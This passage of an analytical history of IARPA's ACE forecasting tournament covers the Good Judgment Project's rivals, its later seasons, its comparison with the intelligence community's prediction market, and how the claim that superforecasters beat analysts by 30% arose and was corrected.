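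The timing suggests that IARPA let the contracts lapse instead of cancelling them. Its schedule called for an assessment in month 23 and a decision on renewal in month 24. Jacobs's contract took effect on 25 May 2011, so month 24 fell in the spring of 2013, and Hanson and colleagues say George Mason's ACE market ended in May 2013.

The four rivals may not all have lasted through Year 2. In *Wanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias written during ACE's second year, Robin Hanson, an economist on the George Mason team, described the tournament as a competition between four teams, not five. Hanson may have miscounted or meant GJP's four competitors, but one team could also have left after the first season. According to other accounts, IARPA ended the rivals' funding together after Year 2.

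In answers to questions in early 2015, IARPA said that GJP had outperformed the other teams by so much that it became the only one funded from Year 3. Some of the answers read as though GJP's researchers wrote them, so this account is not fully independent. Good Judgment Inc. likewise says that GJP's performance was "so strong" that IARPA ended the competition. Neither explanation includes the rival teams' scores or shows whether those teams had met their own milestones.

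According to the government's case study, four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters because the work took about an hour a week. The case study does not name the four teams or give this as a reason for ending their funding. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers says that GJP "recruited more people than the other teams" and had better access to people who could find volunteers.

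The rival teams seem to have found it harder to keep people active than to sign them up. George Mason had more than 1,000 volunteers in 2012, but only about 300 used its market in a typical month. Applied Research Associates had over 2,000 registered contributors by October 2012 and was launching a new website to attract more, according to *Intelligence agencies turn to crowdsourcing*, an article reposted by Infowarrior. By January 2012, Budescu and Chen's 1,233 forecasters had answered an average of 10 of the site's 104 questions, and only 420 had answered ten or more. Forecasters in GJP's ordinary teams answered an average of 61 questions in Year 2.

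Tetlock and colleagues say that recruiting better forecasters gave GJP an advantage of about 10%. If they are right, recruitment can explain only part of GJP's lead, because a 40% lead would still have been about 33% without that advantage (1 − 0.60/0.90).

Eva Chen was a postdoctoral researcher on a rival team and joined GJP after her team shut down. She told Popular Science that whenever a question closed, she could see GJP beating both her team and the crowd. She said this was because her team had concentrated on sophisticated algorithms, while GJP had concentrated on people and turned to statistics only afterwards.

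Chen knew both teams' work, but by the time of the interview she was chief scientist at Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' services. Her contrast also understates the importance of GJP's algorithms, since statistical aggregation was the largest single source of its advantage in Tetlock and colleagues' own breakdown. GJP seems to have won by working on both its forecasters and its algorithms.

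Hanson had reached a similar conclusion before the rivals lost their funding, writing that "the best way to get good crowd wisdom is to have a good crowd" and that a few dozen of George Mason's thousands of participants supplied most of the value. This is stronger evidence than Chen's account because Hanson was still competing against GJP and had no stake in superforecasting.

George Mason lost its place in ACE but kept IARPA's support. MIRI's *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013) quotes the team's May 2013 announcement that DAGGRE would move from geopolitics to science and technology "to better use its combinatorial capabilities". Its new market, SciCast, was part of another IARPA programme, Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST), which ran from June 2013 to June 2015. IARPA's *ForeST* lists George Mason as a lead contractor, alongside SRI International,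 one of Jacobs's former partners in ACE. Charles Twardy led both DAGGRE and SciCast.

The money may have come through the same contract. *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2014) acknowledges the contract number that Berea and colleagues cited in 2012, although this could refer to work done before the change. IARPA evidently thought George Mason's approach was worth pursuing on other questions. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* later reported that SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%, but both the benchmarks and the questions were different from ACE's.

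### The rivals' discoveries

Tetlock and colleagues warned against assuming that the winners of such a tournament contribute most to science, and they credited several discoveries to the other teams. One was Budescu and Chen's method, which Tetlock's group valued because it separates a group's contributors from its free-riders. Chen, by then at the University of Pennsylvania, co-authored the article that gave this credit.

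They also credited research on correcting individual forecasts before combining them. Brandon Turner, Steyvers and colleagues had shown that aggregation works better after adjusting forecasts for overconfidence or underconfidence. Christopher Karvetski, Twardy and colleagues had shown that it also works better after correcting probabilities that don't add up, as when someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening.

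Steyvers and colleagues had also proposed judging forecasters by the "area under the curve", the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. A team that gave 60% to everything that happened and 40% to everything that didn't would have a perfect score of 1 on this measure, but a mediocre Brier score of 0.32.

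The size of GJP's lead could have depended on the choice of measure. Extremizing, one of GJP's most effective techniques, improved its score under IARPA's measure, the Brier score. It would not have improved the area under the curve, which some rivals preferred, because extremizing every forecast by the same power moves them all closer to 0 or 1 without changing their order.

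## The last two seasons and later uses of the figures (2013–2026)

GJP forecast for two more seasons after IARPA stopped funding its rivals in 2013. According to Luckbox, it then competed against control groups and intelligence analysts while trying to match IARPA's benchmarks. Year 3 had 161 questions, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment Inc. Subtracting the first three seasons' questions from the four-season total of 498 leaves about 138 for Year 4, so roughly 60% of the tournament's questions came after the rivals had left.

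GJP also kept experimenting on its own volunteers. Mellers and colleagues report that teams beat people working alone in all four years, and Kokotajlo reports that training also improved accuracy in all four. In the later seasons, GJP combined its two kinds of training into one module and revised it after observing its best forecasters.

### The margin over the control group

The main accounts by IARPA and GJP's leaders give no separate margin over the official control group for Year 3 or Year 4. Goldstein's IARPA briefing of February 2016, given after the tournament had ended, still used a single figure of more than 50%. The government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, gives about 70% after two years and "more than 70 percent" by the programme's end. Its listed contact, Steven Rieber, had also used the "more than 50%" figure, which suggests that IARPA meant the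 lower figure as a safe minimum.

If each of the case study's figures is an average over all the questions asked up to that point, GJP's margin in the last two seasons must have been around 70% or higher, because most of the questions came from those seasons. But "by the program's end" could also refer to the final season alone.

Tetlock told a class in August 2015 that GJP had beaten IARPA's fourth-year target in the first year "and in all subsequent years", which puts every season above 50%. Mellers and colleagues give a margin of "as much as 60%" for GJP's algorithm. This is lower than the case study's figure, but it may refer to GJP's own control group. They also write that GJP won "by a wide margin each year", although it had no rival teams in the last two years.

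Kokotajlo writes that GJP "consistently" beat the control group by more than 60%. His source is the passage in *Superforecasting* on the first two seasons, so his claim is not evidence about the later ones.

### The intelligence community's prediction market

The best-known result from Year 3 is a comparison with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it before its funding ran out in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

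Seth Goldstein of IARPA and three colleagues compared this market with GJP on 139 of the Year 3 questions. Their paper remained unpublished, but a 2022 forum review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb), describes its methods and results. GJP's most accurate method had a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the market, a difference of 34.7% when calculated from the unrounded scores.

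On a two-outcome question, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 66% would score 0.23. Goldstein's 2016 briefing equates a score of 0.15 with a probability of about 72%. The briefing's 0.15 for ACE probably comes from this comparison. If so, it describes a year when the rival teams no longer took part, and combining it with GJP's earlier leads over them would mix different seasons.

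GJP's winning algorithm, All Surveys Logit, took the latest forecasts from people who stated probabilities directly, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremized the combined forecast. The pool included thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. The 34.7% that Goldstein's team reported is therefore the lead of GJP's whole system over a market of analysts, not the lead of the superforecasters alone.

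The two sides also combined forecasts differently. GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the ICPM, but a simple average of GJP's forecasts did notably worse than the ICPM. If that average scored worse than 0.23, GJP's best method beat it by more than 35%. This is the nearest thing to a Year 3 margin over an unweighted crowd, although the crowd was GJP's own and not the official control group.

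Goldstein's team picked All Surveys Logit from about twenty algorithms after seeing the results. Choosing the winner afterwards tends to overstate its advantage, but probably not by much here, because several other GJP methods came within 2% of it. The scoring may also have helped GJP, because its survey forecasters competed under the day-averaged Brier score, which can reward exaggerated forecasts, while the traders in both markets were not competing under that score.

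GJP's lead may also have come from paying its volunteers, which Goldstein's team reportedly listed as a possible reason. The team also suggested that analysts might give secret information too much weight just because it is secret.

Participation was probably lower in the ICPM, which averaged about 44 forecasts per person over ten years. GJP's ordinary team members made about 98 each (1.6 × 61) in Year 2 alone. A market with few trades can be slow to reflect news.

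Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that the ICPM's traders were a small, self-selected group who may have been better than their colleagues at numerical forecasting. If so, GJP's lead over the average analyst would be larger than its lead over the market. On the other hand, Christian Ruhl, commenting on Arb's review, noted that analysts usually specialize and may have used the market to try questions outside their field, where their forecasts would not be expert opinion.

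The market was also separate from the agencies' normal work, which is mostly written reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 41 such reports by asking readers to turn verbal forecasts into probabilities. Samotin and colleagues cite research that found the market more accurate than traditional reports. Mandel objected that the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on the readers, because those who were better forecasters themselves also assigned more accurate probabilities to the reports' forecasts.

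### How the 30% claim spread

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% predates the Year 3 results. In *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius reported that GJP's "top forecasters" had performed "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to secret data. He attributed the finding to a participant in the project and did not mention a prediction market.

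Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed by then, so the column cannot have relied on the full comparison. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest Ignatius may have seen data from Year 2 but say they do not know. Ruhl says someone leaked information about ACE to Ignatius and that the agencies never denied the claim. The 30% and 34.7% figures may therefore come from different seasons, and their similarity made it easy to treat one as the source of the other.

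In 2015 Tetlock said Ignatius's column had reported that GJP outperformed a prediction market of professional analysts "by 25 or 30 percent", but the column did not mention a market. Tetlock said he could discuss the result only because Ignatius had written about it, so he may have known more about the comparison than the column revealed. Kokotajlo later repeated Tetlock's version.

GJP's researchers then helped spread the less accurate version. In a 2017 article, Mellers, Tetlock and others cited Goldstein's paper for the claim that superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30%. *Superforecasters*, Karvetski's 2021 white paper for Good Judgment Inc., put the lead at "over 30%" and did not mention the market or the ordinary forecasters.

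| Year | Source | Who did better | Compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The Washington Post | GJP's "top forecasters" | The average analyst | About 30% |
| 2015 | Tetlock | GJP | The analysts' market | 25–30% |
| 2017 | Mellers, Tetlock and others | Superforecasters | Analysts | Roughly 30% |
| 2021 | Karvetski | Superforecasters | Analysts | Over 30% |
| 2022 or later | Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler | GJP's best methods | The analysts' market | 34.7% |

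Arb's March 2022 review called the 30% claim a misconception but at first made part of the same mistake by describing Goldstein's winning method as "superforecasters". A reader, Tim Oliver, pointed out that most of the people in the pool were ordinary forecasters. Arb changed the wording two days after publication, and within another week a representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler later acknowledged that "imprecise language" on the company's website had added to the confusion.

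Readers who confuse the analysts with the official control group overstate GJP's lead over the analysts even more, because GJP's reported margins over the control group are about twice the lead that Goldstein's team measured. Popular summaries encourage this mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* says GJP's methods beat "everyone else in open competition", including thousands of people in the intelligence services, but the analysts were not one of the competing teams.

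### The dispute over the analysts

Good Judgment Inc. and its critics agree on the 34.7% figure but disagree about how much of it reflects better forecasters. Arb attributes part of the gap to the way GJP combined its forecasts. GJP's market and its surveys drew on broadly similar volunteers, yet the market only matched the ICPM, while the best survey algorithm was far more accurate than both. The ICPM's analysts might therefore have closed much of the gap if someone had surveyed them and applied the same algorithm.

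Other results from the tournament support this argument. The case study concludes that surveys outperformed prediction markets for collecting forecasts when combined with ACE's algorithms. Tetlock said that the superforecasters beat GJP's own market by 25–30%, about the same margin by which GJP beat the analysts' market. A gap of that size could therefore appear even when no analysts were involved.

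Arb's argument does not show that the algorithm explains the whole gap. GJP's surveys included superforecasters, who had no market of their own in Year 3, so some of the surveys' lead over GJP's market may have come from better forecasters. Oliver also objected that nobody had separated the effects of the algorithm, the payments and the analysts' possible bias towards secret information.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler defend the company's record with an indirect comparison. In Year 4, GJP gave superforecasters their own prediction market, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM by 34.7% the year before, so they present the indirect comparison as the closest available one between superforecasters and analysts using the same kind of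 platform.

It is suggestive, but it assumes the Year 3 lead would have carried over to Year 4's questions. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove the two methods were equally accurate. They also call GJP's lead over the analysts unsurprising because GJP was 35% to 72% ahead of the other research teams "during this period". Those teams had lost their funding before Year 3, so that lead must date from an earlier season.

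The evidence supports the company's narrower claim that GJP's methods produced more accurate forecasts than the agencies' market, but it does not show that superforecasters are 30% better than analysts. GJP's market tied with the agencies' market even though its traders had no access to classified information, which fits Ignatius's larger point that secret data does not necessarily improve forecasts.

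### Later uses of the results

The intelligence agencies made little use of either system. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the ICPM or ACE. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the ICPM. The agencies circulated GJP's training module, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use ACE-style forecasts in finished reports. When asked how such projects could become permanent, 60% of the interviewees raised bureaucratic obstacles, 56% a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% a lack of awareness that the methods were accurate.

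Outside government, Kokotajlo cited GJP's margins as a reason to study and copy its methods. Writing for AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, he inferred that good forecasting depends on past performance, frequent updating, teamwork and the "outside view", which means estimating from how often similar events have happened. He recommended using the outside view much more, but warned that the lessons might not apply to AI because GJP's questions concerned geopolitical events at most a few years away. The margins support GJP's methods as a package, not the outside view in particular. The main evidence for the outside view is that forecasts whose authors reported using comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best technique from the training.

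Karvetski's white paper tested whether superforecasters kept their advantage after the tournament. It compared 219 of them with 14,179 users of Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting site, on 108 questions between 2015 and 2021. It matched forecasts made on the same question on the same day so that both groups had access to the same news.

| | Superforecasters | Public users | Superforecasters' lead |
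|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual score | 0.166 | 0.259 | 35.9% |
| Score of combined forecasts | 0.146 | 0.195 | 25.1% |

The lead shrank when Karvetski combined each group's forecasts, because the public users gained more from aggregation. The comparison is a company's assessment of its own forecasters, some of whom joined after the tournament. It is still good evidence of lasting skill, but the public users are not equivalent to IARPA's control group, so the 25.1% cannot be used to update the ACE margins.

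IARPA (2017) announced the public release of the millions of forecasts GJP had collected over all four years. Outside researchers can use them to check parts of GJP's record and make new comparisons among its forecasters and algorithms. Because these are GJP's own data, researchers would need other data to reproduce its margin over the official control group.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a June 2026 paper, uses the four seasons of GJP data to test whether a language model can identify good forecasters from their written reasoning. Scores based on the explanations were useful, but a forecaster's accuracy in the previous year was the best predictor of their accuracy in the next. This agrees with the earlier figures that Kokotajlo cites from *Superforecasting*, in which forecasters' performance in successive years had a correlation of 0.65 and about 70% of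 superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Tetlock and Karvetski are among the paper's authors, so it is not an independent check on GJP. Its results strengthen the case that GJP's best forecasters had lasting skill, but they do not give a new estimate of the team's lead over the control group or its rivals.
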